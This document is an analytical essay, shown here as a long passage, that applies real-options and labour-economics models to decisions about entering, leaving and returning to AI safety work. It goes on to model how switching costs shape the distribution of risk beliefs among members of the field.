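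The model predicts that workers whose initial beliefs favour their first occupation more strongly are less likely ever to leave it, take longer if they do leave, and switch fewer times in total. Its least obvious prediction is that if switching costs are low, a worker's second switch comes sooner than her first. A worker who has just switched is nearly indifferent between her old and new occupations, so a little evidence can send her back.

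Gorry and colleagues tested these predictions on 2,686 American high-school graduates in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, following them from age 18 to 28. They classed each job as blue-collar or white-collar. About 36% of the workers never switched between the two, 18% switched once and the rest switched more than once. The survey didn't record what the workers believed about their abilities, so the economists predicted each person's chance of starting in a white-collar job from background information, including parents' schooling, sex, class rank and test scores, and treated that chance as a measure of the person's initial belief.

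All four predictions held. Among people who started in white-collar work, those with a predicted chance 10 points higher were 9.8 points less likely ever to switch, and took about three months longer if they did. The 1,227 people who switched at least twice took an average of 2.8 years to make the first switch and 1.9 years for the second.

The evidence for learning is suggestive, but the measure of belief is indirect. Sex and test scores may affect which jobs employers offer as well as what workers think of themselves. The comparison of first and second switches includes only people who made both within about a decade, and the economists acknowledge that this cut-off could bias the averages up or down.

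In this model, a worker is uncertain about her own ability, not the importance of a field. She learns about her ability by doing a job, and learns faster in some jobs than in others, whereas an outsider can read most of the published evidence about AI risk without joining the field. The prediction of a quick second switch also depends on low switching costs. Someone who joins AI safety at a risk estimate of 14.7% and would leave at 7.7% starts far from her exit threshold, though she may still leave quickly if she discovers that she isn't good at the work.

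*Switching Occupational Categories* (Gorry, Gorry and colleagues, 2019) uses a later version of the model to estimate the value of being able to switch. The option is worth 67 months of the average 18-year-old's best potential wage, but less than one month's by age 49. Older workers know more about themselves and have less time to benefit from what they learn. When the economists held beliefs and occupations at their age-18 levels, the value still fell with age, but more slowly, so having less time makes the option less valuable even for a worker with just as much left to learn.

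### Short timelines

People in AI safety use the word *timeline* for the date by which they expect AI to reach some transformative level of ability. A short timeline can have the same effect as being close to retirement, because it leaves a person fewer years in which to recover the cost of joining. After the expected date, the catastrophe may have happened, the danger may have passed, or AI systems may be doing the research themselves.

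If she has T years left and discounts at a rate ρ, a payment of 1 a year is worth

a(T) = (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ

in total. An entry cost of k is worth paying only if the yearly payoff is at least 1 + k/a(T), leaving option value aside. The table applies this formula with a discount rate of 2.5%, and converts the payoffs into risk estimates by the proportional rule.

| Years left | Break-even payoff, entry costs 1 year's pay | As a risk estimate | Risk estimate if entry costs 4 years' pay |
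|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.025 | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 1.21 | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 13.5% | 23.8% |

Someone who faces Dixit's large entry cost and has five years left needs a risk estimate of 18.5% just to cover that cost. If her career were endless, she would join at 14.7%, even with the value of waiting included.

Ha and Jeon (2026), in *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities*, studied a worker who can change jobs repeatedly before a fixed retirement date while also saving and investing. One of their results gives the minimum time she needs for a better-paid job to repay the cost of moving. If the move costs d, raises her income by Δ a year and r is the interest rate, the time remaining must exceed

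−(1/r) ln(1 − rd/Δ)

This is the formula behind the table, solved for time instead of income. If the worth of safety work is counted as income, an engineer who estimates the risk at 12% gains 0.2 years' pay annually by joining. If entry costs a year's pay and the interest rate is 2.5%, she needs 5.3 years to recover it. At 11% she needs 11.5 years. At 10.2% she can never recover it, because the interest on the entry cost is greater than the gain.

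A short horizon can also change which job is worth moving to. In one of Ha and Jeon's examples, a worker with no income can pay 1 to enter a job that pays 1 a year, or pay 3 to enter one that pays 2 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, she should take the better-paid job if she has more than about 2.2 years left, and the cheaper move if she has between 1.1 and 2.2. With less time than that, she should stay where she is. By analogy, an engineer with a short timeline might take a safety job that uses her existing skills rather than spend several years retraining as a researcher.

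Ha and Jeon also proved that when moving in either direction has a cost, there is a final period before retirement in which changing jobs isn't worthwhile unless conditions become extreme. The cost of leaving can therefore keep a member in the field as retirement approaches. If leaving costs three months' pay, and again ignoring option value, she should leave when her risk estimate falls to 9.1% with three years to go, but only when it falls to 7.5% with one year to go.

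### Waiting when time is short

The engineer gives up more by waiting a year when she has fewer years left to work. Suppose entry costs a year's pay, and her yearly gain from choosing safety work over her outside option is just enough to recover that cost. Next year that gain will rise or fall by 0.35 of a year's pay, with equal chances, and then stay there. If it falls, safety work will no longer be better than her outside option. Waiting gives her an even chance of avoiding a wasted year's pay, but she gives up the first year's gain. In an endless career, she gives up only 0.025 of a year's pay, and waiting leaves her better off by about half a year's pay. With three years left, she gives up 0.35 of a year's pay, and the benefit of waiting shrinks to about two months' pay.

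Nobody knows in advance when safety work will become pointless, whereas Ha and Jeon's worker knows her retirement date. Suppose safety work could become pointless at any moment and will last five years on average. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 22.5%. With an entry cost of one year's pay and a volatility of 10%, Dixit's equations give an entry threshold of 14.1% and an exit threshold of 8.7%, compared with 12.4% and 8.3% for an endless career. The entry cost accounts for the whole rise in the entry threshold. The extra margin a worker requires because of uncertainty falls slightly, from 2.2 percentage points to 1.8.

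This calculation holds the volatility of her estimate constant, which may be wrong. If transformative AI is only a few years away, evidence about its dangers may arrive faster, which would widen the band again.

Timelines and risk estimates can also change together. News of a sudden advance in AI might raise an outsider's risk estimate from 12% to 13% while cutting her timeline from ten years to three. Before the news, her estimate was above the 11.1% needed to repay an entry cost of one year's pay. The shorter timeline raises that threshold to 13.5%, so she has less reason to join even though she is more worried.

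That conclusion assumes that a year of safety work is worth the same however many years remain. Many people with short timelines would disagree, because they think safety work matters most in the last years before transformative AI. If she could do as much good in three years as in ten, each year of work would be worth about three times as much, and the estimate at which she would recover a year's pay would fall from 11.1% to about 4.4%. So whether a short timeline should draw people into the field or keep them out depends less on option value than on whether their work can still make a difference in the time left.

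## What it costs to enter, leave and return to AI safety work

The thresholds so far are based on entry costs ranging from a few weeks' pay to four years' pay, and on the assumption that returning costs as much as entering. Real careers can differ on both counts, so it helps to separate four costs: one-time costs of entering, leaving and returning, and a yearly cost of staying, such as lower pay.

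### Which threshold each cost moves

The first row of the table repeats an earlier case, in which the engineer breaks even at a risk estimate of 10% and her estimate has a volatility of 10% a year. First entry and return each cost about five months' pay, and leaving is free. Each later row shows the solution to Dixit's equations with one cost changed.

| Change | Joins at | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|
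| None | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| First entry costs twice as much | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Safety work pays less, by 10% of her outside pay | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Leaving also costs five months' pay | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Returning is free | 11.1% | 10.0% |

A higher cost of first entry deters outsiders but doesn't affect members, for whom it is sunk. Lower pay raises the thresholds for joining and leaving by about a point each, so people are slower to join and quicker to leave, but the band between the thresholds stays about as wide.

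The difficulty of leaving AI safety work keeps members in, but it also discourages outsiders from joining if they foresee it. Someone who doesn't expect her friendships to end up inside the field will underestimate how hard it is to leave, and so will join at a lower estimate of AI risk than she should.

Making return free has the largest effect on when members leave, because when leaving is free, the cost of returning is the only reason they delay. The difficulty of first getting in is therefore only an indirect guide to when a member will leave.

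### Getting in

A student who wants to join the field may give up little more than the time spent on applications, but an engineer in her thirties may have to give up her salary while she looks for work, with no guarantee of finding any. Dan MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models an engineer called Alice who has saved enough to spend six months applying for AI safety jobs.

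Searching costs her c a year. She makes λ applications a year, and each has a probability p of producing an offer. A safety job would be worth ΔU a year more to her than her present one, counting both her income and the good she would do, and she discounts the future at a rate δ. Offers arrive at a rate of λp a year, and each is worth ΔU/δ in total. The search is worth its cost if λpΔU/δ is greater than c, so the break-even chance for each application is

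p* = cδ/(λΔU)

The formula doesn't include her savings. If one month of searching is worth its cost, so is the next, and a longer search multiplies the expected gain or loss without changing its sign.

In MacKinlay's example, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000, a rate of $50,000 a year. If she makes 24 applications a year and the discount rate is one third, each application must bring an expected gain of about $690 a year to justify the search. If a safety job would be worth $20,000 a year more to her, she breaks even when each application has a 3.5% chance of success. Twelve applications in six months would then give her about a one in three chance of an offer, so the search can be reasonable even though it will probably fail.

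The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. A rate of one third suits someone who expects the job to matter for only about three years. At the 2.5% used for an endless career, the break-even chance per application falls to about 0.26%, and Alice would accept a 97% chance that her attempt fails. MacKinlay leaves out risk aversion, which would deter many people even at much lower chances of failure.

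We can use his model to calculate the entry cost in Dixit's. If Alice keeps searching, an offer takes 1/(λp) years on average, so the expected cost of getting one is c/(λp). At her break-even point, that is about $60,000. Her donations of $18,000 a year are roughly a tenth of her income, so the entry cost is about four months' pay. If each application were half as likely to lead to an offer, the cost would be about eight months' pay.

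### How good the odds are

Alice's biggest difficulty is that she doesn't know p. Competition for one well-known route gives some idea of it. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and a scoring system ranked the rest. About 600 people reached the last stage, applying to individual mentors, and about 120 received offers.

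That is 5.5% of everyone who applied and 20% of those who reached the last stage. A fellowship place is not a permanent job, and applicants' chances vary widely. But an engineer can apply before she resigns, and if she reaches the last stage, she learns her chances are much better than average. MacKinlay recommends low-commitment tests like this. He also suggests applying for a career-transition grant, which would reduce the cost of the search, and treating a refusal as a reason to lower one's estimate of p.

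Encouragement from individuals seems to be a poor substitute. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how people who ought to know, including a government official, kept saying that its writer sounded "super-qualified". The writer could not reconcile this with a string of unsuccessful applications.

Interviews with people trying to enter the field suggest that the job search can be long, even for those who stay in their current jobs while they look. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on conversations with 18 experienced professionals and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences, and 300 hours is almost two months of full-time work. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight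 stages in eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total.

Some employers ask candidates to attend in-person work trials lasting several days, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or lives far from the few cities where the field is concentrated. At least three of the interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven said they had reached a point where they could no longer justify continuing.

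Those seven had incurred much of the cost of entry without getting in, which can't happen in Dixit's model. The sample is small, and most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety recruitment, so people with frustrating experiences are probably overrepresented. The sample is therefore better evidence of what the costs consist of than of how large they usually are.

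### What the job is worth when many people want it

Competition also affects the value of getting hired. If Alice takes a job that someone almost as good would have done, her contribution is only the difference between them. MacKinlay considers N applicants for K jobs and assumes that employers always pick the best. Alice's contribution then depends on how talent is distributed.

Suppose first that talent follows an exponential distribution, in which the best candidates are good but not extraordinary. One more applicant raises the field's expected output by μK/N, where μ is the average applicant's impact, and has a K/N chance of being hired. Her expected contribution if hired is therefore μ, however crowded the field becomes. This isn't enough for Alice, because a safety job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations.

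If instead a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, being hired from a large pool is evidence that Alice is one of them, so her expected contribution grows with the number of competitors. MacKinlay finds the opposite problem in this case, that people keep applying until the pool is more than ten times as large as would be best for the field, because each applicant gives up so little by applying again. Nobody has measured which distribution is closer to the truth.

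The $78,000 is a cost of staying, because Alice gives it up every year. It is about 43% of her present income. If her break-even risk estimate would be 10% without this loss, the proportional rule puts it at 14.3% with the loss. The yearly loss matters more for her than the four months' pay it costs to enter, and it makes her more likely to leave when her risk estimate falls.

### Getting out

Someone leaving AI safety can usually quit her job with a few weeks' notice, but she may also have to find somewhere else to live and a new social life. In places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are close together, her colleagues may also be her housemates and most of her friends. Her work may also have become part of how she sees herself, especially if she joined the field at 20 and has never done anything else.

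Stepping back from work that she believes could help prevent a catastrophe is also morally difficult. This difficulty is easy to count twice. If she feels she ought to stay because the risk is still 9%, the payoff from staying already includes that concern. Guilt is a separate cost only if she would feel it even after deciding that her work was no longer worthwhile. If the guilt fades within a few months, it is a one-time cost of leaving. If it lasts for years, it makes every alternative career less attractive and lowers both her thresholds, much as a pay rise would.

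Social ties can also make leaving easier. Someone who is unhappy among her colleagues, or exhausted by thinking about catastrophe at work and at home, may want to get away from them. People who joined in mid-career often still have friends, a partner and a professional network outside the field, so they may lose less by leaving than people who joined as students, even if they gave up more to enter.

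Staff at AI companies may also have financial reasons to stay. Suppose a company has promised a researcher shares worth a year of her outside pay, which it will hand over gradually during the next two years. During that time, staying earns her an extra half-year's pay annually. Ignoring option value, this lowers her break-even risk estimate from 10% to 5%, and she would stay at any estimate above that. Her break-even estimate returns to 10% when she receives the last shares, so a single grant delays her departure by two years at most, though a new grant could extend the delay.

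But the shares depend on her staying at the company, so she could keep them if she moved from its safety team to its product team. She could also keep a work visa that depends on her employer. Both make it harder to resign, and may even make it easier to move out of AI safety within the company than to take a safety job elsewhere.

### Coming back

Someone returning to AI safety work starts from a different position than a newcomer. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had too few senior researchers to supervise junior staff, so they preferred people who could work independently from the start. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

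A former member already has such colleagues. She also knows which achievements employers in the field look for, whereas nine of the candidates in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they did not. Her chance of success per application should therefore be higher than when she first applied, which would lower her entry cost, c/(λp). If her chance is three times as high, her entry cost is a third of what it was.

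Time away reduces this advantage. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years. Someone away that long might still have her references but would have to relearn much of the job. A year in a related job would probably reduce the advantage less than three years in an unrelated one.

A respected researcher who takes a break may find it easy to return, while a junior one who leaves before anyone knows her work well may find it hard.

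### Who can leave cheaply

The strongest argument against hysteresis in AI safety is that many people in the field have excellent alternatives. A researcher who can train and test large models has skills that technology companies want for other purposes. She may be able to double her salary by leaving a non-profit, and if she works at an AI company, she may only have to change teams. If she can return just as easily, her switching costs might amount to a week's pay, which would make her band only about one percentage point wide.

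The interviews by MATS support part of this argument. AI companies separate research on safety methods from building those methods into their products. The product work needs senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with their existing engineers. People who moved into safety from an ordinary engineering team can probably move back.

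High pay elsewhere has a different effect from being able to leave easily. If the engineer's outside option starts to pay 20% more, her break-even estimate rises from 10% to 12%, and she may leave without changing her view of the risk. But if it has always paid 20% more, she took that into account when she joined, so the higher pay doesn't mean she is about to leave.

The organisations that MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over routine programming, and judgement about what to build or study to become more valuable. If they are right, junior researchers may find it harder to get jobs outside AI safety, while established researchers may find it easier.

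Policy specialists probably have fewer alternatives, though there is less evidence for this. Employers told MATS that good candidates for this work needed direct experience of government as well as knowledge of policy, because much of what matters is hard to learn from reading. An official who spent ten years in a legislature before moving into AI policy could take that experience to another policy area, but someone who has worked only on regulating advanced AI has far fewer jobs to choose from and may have to accept lower pay while learning a new subject.

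Employers can also misjudge experience gained elsewhere. Three organisations in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had trouble assessing credentials from outside the field. A public health worker who had spent most of a 20-year career in government commented on the article that they had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. An employer outside AI safety might similarly struggle to judge someone whose main credential was a fellowship it had never heard of.

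### Switching costs measured in other work

Economists have estimated switching costs for whole workforces from how rarely people move to better-paid work. If workers stay in a shrinking industry while similar workers earn much more elsewhere, moving must be costly, and economists can use a statistical model to calculate how large the cost would have to be to keep them there.

Estimates of the cost of changing sectors are surprisingly high. Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren used American data from 1976 to 2001 and estimated the average cost of moving between broad sectors at more than six times the average yearly wage. In *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro (2014) found median costs in Brazil of 1.4 to 2.7 times the average yearly wage, with large differences between people. Experience in one sector was also only partly useful in another, which made moving harder.

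Traiberman (2015), in *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade*, studied moves between occupations as well as sectors, using Danish records with more than two million observations a year. The median cost of changing occupation was about ten years' income, and it rose with age. Changing sector but keeping one's occupation cost about a third as much as changing occupation within a sector. Bartik (2018) studied American workers exposed to competition from China or to the boom in hydraulic fracturing, and also found that changing location, sector or occupation cost several times annual income on average.

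Dixit's entry cost of four years' pay is well within this range. Under the assumptions above, with free exit, the engineer joins at 12.8% and leaves at 8.2% if entry and return both cost 1.4 years' pay. If they cost ten years' pay, she joins at 17.8% and leaves at 7.2%. Making the cost seven times larger therefore lowers the exit threshold by only one percentage point.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to AI safety. They include anything that keeps people where they are, such as a liking for the job, a spouse's career or a lack of vacancies, and not only money spent on moving. They also describe the average worker, while those who move tend to face lower costs. In Traiberman's model, the cost varies randomly from year to year, and workers are more likely to move when it is low.

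The estimates also depend on how well the models represent uncertainty. A model that includes too little uncertainty will overestimate the costs, because even small costs can cause delays when people are uncertain.

Traiberman's finding that changing sector costs less than changing occupation may be the most useful one for AI safety. A software engineer who becomes an engineer at a safety organisation keeps her occupation, while one who becomes a policy analyst changes it. If the ratio Traiberman found in Denmark held for them, moving to the engineering job would cost about a third as much as moving to the policy job. It is reasonable to trust that ratio more than the estimate of ten years' income.

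Changing subject may also reduce the impact of a researcher's work. Ryan Hill and colleagues examined 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, measuring how far each researcher's new work was from their earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that this "pivot penalty" appeared in every field and at every career stage, and that it has grown over time.

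If the penalty fades as a researcher learns her new subject, it is part of the cost of entry. If it lasts, it is a yearly cost that raises both thresholds. She may also face a second penalty if she returns to her old subject, which would give her a reason to stay.

Changing direction may not cause the whole penalty. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but pointed to other possible explanations, including the time it takes for work to be rewarded and changes in what journals prefer to publish. The reviewer also thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. In AI safety, a further problem is that a paper's impact on other researchers is a poor measure of how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. The distance moved also matters. A machine learning researcher who starts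 studying how to detect deception in language models has moved much less far than a physicist who does the same.

### Four kinds of career

The last table applies Dixit's equations to four kinds of career, two of which have a lower-cost and a higher-cost version. The costs are guesses guided by the evidence above, measured in months of outside pay. The entry cost includes the expected cost of unsuccessful applications. Every case uses a break-even estimate of 10%, a volatility of 10% a year and a career that never ends, so only the costs differ.

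| Person | Cost to enter / leave / return | Joins at | Leaves at | Width of band, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student choosing a first job | 1 / 0 / 1 | 10.9% | 9.2% | 1.7 |
| Mid-career engineer, short search | 4 / 0 / 2 | 11.4% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Mid-career engineer, long search | 12 / 2 / 6 | 12.4% | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| Policy specialist with few alternatives | 4 / 6 / 4 | 12.1% | 8.3% | 3.8 |
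| Laboratory researcher who can change teams | 2 / 0 / 1 | 11.1% | 9.2% | 1.9 |
| Laboratory researcher who would have to change countries | 6 / 6 / 6 | 12.3% | 8.2% | 4.1 |

The bands differ less than the costs do, as the cube-root rule suggests. Leaving and returning costs the researcher in the last row twelve times as much as it costs the student, but her band is less than two and a half times as wide. Large errors in the guessed costs would therefore change the widths only moderately.

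Other assumptions matter more. If half of the job's value at the break-even point came from things unrelated to the risk, every band would be twice as wide, as in the earlier example. A member with good pay and interesting work might then stay even if her estimate of the risk fell a lot and leaving were easy.

The costs also change during a career. The student in the first row has few ties to the field when she joins. Ten years later, she may have specialised in AI policy, lost touch with other employers and made most of her friends through work. If her costs of leaving and returning have risen to those of the policy specialist, her exit threshold has dropped from 9.2% to 8.3%. If she had known about and faced those costs from the start, she would have joined only at an estimate of 11.9%, instead of 10.9%.

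## How the gap changes the mix of beliefs inside the field

Inside the band of inaction, one person can be in the field and another outside it with the same risk estimate, depending on their histories. Working out what the members believe as a group therefore requires knowing how estimates vary across the population and how they change over time.

The model below is original, and its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

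### A population of changing estimates

Suppose that, among people who have the skills for AI safety work and have thought about the risk, estimates of that risk are normally distributed in log-odds, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5. Let u be the number of standard deviations by which a person's estimate exceeds the median, so that u is 1 at an estimate of 19% and 2 at 51%. Suppose also that everyone joins the field when their u rises to 1.5 (an estimate of 33%) and leaves when it falls to 0.5 (10%). The engineer in the first example, who joined at 30% and stayed at 15%, had similar thresholds.

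The median comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the survey's results with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The assumed distribution puts the middle 90% between 0.4% and 38%, so it understates how many researchers are very worried.

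Each person's estimate also fluctuates, independently of everyone else's, and tends to drift back towards the population average. In symbols,

du = −κu dt + √(2κ) dW

where κ is the strength of the pull towards the average and dW is random noise. Without the pull, estimates would spread ever further apart and the population would never settle. An ideal Bayesian's estimate would not drift back in this predictable way. But the estimates of people who overreact to news and then calm down would, and Augenblick and Rabin found that real forecasters do revise too much.

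### Who is a member inside the band

Everyone above 33% is a member and everyone below 10% is an outsider. Between those thresholds, a person's status depends on her past. Someone at 19% is a member if she reached the 33% entry threshold more recently than the 10% exit threshold.

That past is easy to calculate because fluctuations of this kind are *reversible* in a settled population, which means that a film of everyone's estimates would look statistically the same played backwards. The chance that a person last came from the entry threshold, rather than the exit threshold, therefore equals the chance that she will reach the entry threshold first. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives the general form of this result.

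Call that chance m(u). Over a short time dt, the pull changes its expected value by −κum′dt and the noise changes it by κm″dt. The chance of a future event can't be expected to rise or fall, for the same reason that a Bayesian's average revision must be zero, so the two changes cancel:

m″ = um′

It follows that m′ is proportional to exp(u²/2). Since m is 0 at the exit threshold and 1 at the entry threshold,

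m(u) = [F(u) − F(0.5)] / [F(1.5) − F(0.5)]

where F(u) is the integral of exp(s²/2) from 0 to u. For someone at 19%, this is (1.195 − 0.522)/(2.317 − 0.522), or 37.5%. The strength of the pull, κ, has dropped out. Whether estimates take months or decades to change has no effect on who is a member once the population has settled.

| Risk estimate | u | Share who are members | Share if estimates had no pull |
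|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 14% | 0.75 | 17% | 25% |
| 19% | 1.00 | 38% | 50% |
| 26% | 1.25 | 64% | 75% |
| 33% | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows a random walk with no pull. In that case m″ is zero, and the chance of reaching the entry threshold first rises linearly across the band. The pull makes membership less likely at every point in the band. In the settled population, 69% of people have estimates below the band and 7% above it, so someone in the band is more likely to have entered it from below.

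Physicists have long studied similar problems. *Noise in hysteretic systems and stochastic processes on graphs* (2000) uses the theory of random processes to derive how systems with hysteresis behave in the long run when they are subject to noise.

### What the members believe

The next table compares the whole field with two fields that have no gap, meaning that everyone joins and leaves at the same estimate. The means are in standard deviations above the population median. The percentage beside each mean is the estimate with that log-odds, called the group's *typical estimate* from here on.

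| Joins at / leaves at | Share who are members | Members' mean | Outsiders' mean | Difference | Members who would not join today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 10% | 14.9% | 1.49 (33%) | −0.26 (3.4%) | 1.76 | 55% |
| 19% / 19% | 15.9% | 1.53 (34%) | −0.29 (3.3%) | 1.81 | 0% |
| 33% / 33% | 6.7% | 1.94 (49%) | −0.14 (4.1%) | 2.08 | 0% |

With the gap, more than half the members have estimates below 33%, the level at which they would join today. About one in six is below 19%. The members are still behaving consistently, because each one's estimate rose past 33% at some point and has stayed above 10% since.

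The gap has two opposite effects on the members' average estimate of the risk. People join only when they are unusually worried, which raises the average far above the population's. Their estimates then tend to fall, but most people whose estimates fall stay for a while, which brings the average back down. The bottom row shows the first effect alone. If everyone left as soon as their estimate fell below 33%, the typical member would put the risk at 49%. Because many members stay after becoming less worried, the typical member puts it at 33%, and the field is more than twice as large.

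The field with a single threshold of 19%, in the middle of the band, is the better comparison for judging the overall effect of switching costs, because without those costs the entry and exit thresholds would meet somewhere in between. The field with the gap is almost the same size as this one, and its members' typical estimate differs by only one percentage point. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a survey's average alone whether the field had a wide band or none.

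The spread of members' estimates would give a slightly better clue. Its standard deviation is 0.77 in log-odds with the gap and 0.67 with a single threshold of 19%. Asking members whether they would join today would be far more informative, because the share saying yes would differ by 55 percentage points between the two fields.

Outsiders with estimates inside the band, between 10% and 33%, also remain outside. They make up 16.0% of the population, more than the entire field, and outnumber members in that range by about two to one. If they had once been worried enough to join, they would still be members now. So a capable engineer who puts the risk at 20% and works on something else is not necessarily less sincere than a member with the same estimate.

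Selection can be strong even when joining takes little effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attending took only an evening, yet before the talk the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the audience answered more than two years after the researchers and had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

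The model's median member puts the risk at 31%. A 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, found medians of 20% and 30% on two differently worded questions. The similarity is weak support for the model, since other plausible thresholds would have given a different median. The share of the population who are members is certainly too high in the model, because anyone who wants to join can, whereas the number of paid jobs limits the size of the real field.

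### When the doubters leave first

A better-known account predicts that departures will raise the average strength of a group's beliefs. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, asked why some groups seem to believe more strongly after events have proved them wrong. The usual explanation is that members become more committed in order to avoid admitting a mistake. He suggested that the group could become more extreme even if no individual did, because its most sceptical members would leave first.

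Yudkowsky took the name "evaporative cooling" from a method of cooling a gas. Physicists trap a cloud of atoms behind an energy barrier that only the fastest can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, when doubters leave a group of believers, the average strength of belief among those who remain rises. Yudkowsky added that the doubters had restrained the others, so the remaining members might then push each other to stronger beliefs.

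According to the table of results, departures alone could raise the field's typical estimate from 33% to 49% at most. That would happen if every member with an estimate below 33% left at once, which would remove 55% of the field's people. With the gap in place, most of those people stay and keep the average down. Evaporative cooling therefore predicts that people whose estimates have fallen below the level at which they would join will leave, while hysteresis predicts that most of them will stay.

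One-time costs of leaving and returning keep doubters in the field, while yearly costs of staying drive them out, especially if those costs fall mainly on doubters. A member who no longer finds the danger very plausible may have to argue with her colleagues every week or put up with their disapproval, while a member who thinks the danger is 60% likely does not. Suppose this yearly cost raises the exit threshold from 10% to 19% but leaves the entry threshold at 33%, because newcomers don't foresee it. Once the population settles again, the field shrinks from 14.9% of the population to 10.3%, and its typical estimate rises from 33% to 41%.

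Low pay has a similar effect on the average, but it also deters newcomers. If it raised both thresholds by half a standard deviation, to 51% and 19%, the field would shrink to 5.9% of the population and its typical estimate would be 48%. Even then, 61% of its members would not join today and would stay only because leaving and returning are costly.

An example in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* fits this account of costs well. A few social democrats on a mailing list about transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits) kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of those who stayed stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. A subscriber can leave a mailing list in a minute and return just as easily, so staying preserves almost no option value, and he has to put up with the insults for as long as he stays. Leaving AI safety usually costs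 more than leaving a mailing list.

His other examples are weaker evidence. He wrote that many followers of the novelist Ayn Rand broke away after her affair with Nathaniel Branden became known, leaving a group that was "(reportedly) more fanatical" than before. He also cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of a small group who expected flying saucers to rescue them from a flood in 1954. One member walked out as soon as the saucers failed to appear. According to the book, the rest kept their beliefs and began to recruit. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) found that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. Because no group remained, the case can't show that a group's beliefs grow stronger when its doubters leave.

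### How much the result depends on the width of the band

The finding that 55% of members would not join today is sensitive to the assumed thresholds. The assumed band, from 10% to 33%, is much wider than the bands calculated earlier from switching costs alone. The mid-career engineer with a long job search joined at 12.4% and left at 8.5%, a band 0.42 wide in log-odds, compared with 1.5 here. If everyone instead joined at 23% and left at 16%, a band about as narrow as the engineer's, only 21% of members would not join today. The typical member's estimate would still be about 34%.

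The wide band is plausible if, as in the earlier example, much of the value of a safety job has nothing to do with the risk. It is less plausible for people who care only about the risk and can switch jobs easily.

The result also depends on how widely estimates vary in the population. Among the AI researchers, 5% put the risk at 70% or more, and matching that would take a standard deviation of about 2.3 in log-odds instead of 1.5. With that wider spread and the thresholds still at 33% and 10%, the share of members who would not join today drops from 55% to 35%, and the typical member's estimate rises to 48%. The share drops because people's estimates now fluctuate more while the band between the thresholds stays the same width, so people spend less time inside it.

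### People with different thresholds

The model gives everyone the same thresholds, but real people's thresholds differ. Economists usually handle such differences with the Preisach model, which began as a description of magnets. *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling* (Mayergoyz and Korman, 2021) describes each person or firm as a switch that turns on when some input rises to α and turns off when it falls to a lower value, β. The total output is the sum over all the switches, weighted by how common each pair of thresholds is.

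The sum behaves differently from any one switch, because the switches turn on one after another as the input rises and turn off in a different order as it falls. *Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (2026), which applies the Preisach model to gig workers' decisions to accept jobs, calls the result selective memory, because only swings in the input large enough to turn some switches on or off have a lasting effect.

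All the switches in the Preisach model respond to the same input, such as an interest rate. In AI safety, each person has their own estimate of the risk, so a model of the field has to combine varied thresholds with varied estimates. Suppose a third of the population has the original thresholds, a third joins at 19% and leaves at 5%, and a third joins at 51% and leaves at 19%. The field then contains 17.0% of the population, and its typical estimate falls from 33% to 27%. The share of members who would not join today falls only slightly, from 55% to 51%.

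The typical estimate falls because people with low thresholds join more readily and stay longer. They are a third of the population but 59% of the members. Someone who takes a safety job mainly because she enjoys the research might have a low threshold. Her presence lowers the field's average without anyone changing their estimate, so a survey of members' beliefs could be hard to interpret when thresholds vary.

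### Lasting differences between people

The model also assumes that everyone's estimate drifts back to the same average, but some people are probably more worried than others throughout their lives. A one-time survey can't separate these lasting differences from temporary fluctuations, because both add to the spread of answers.

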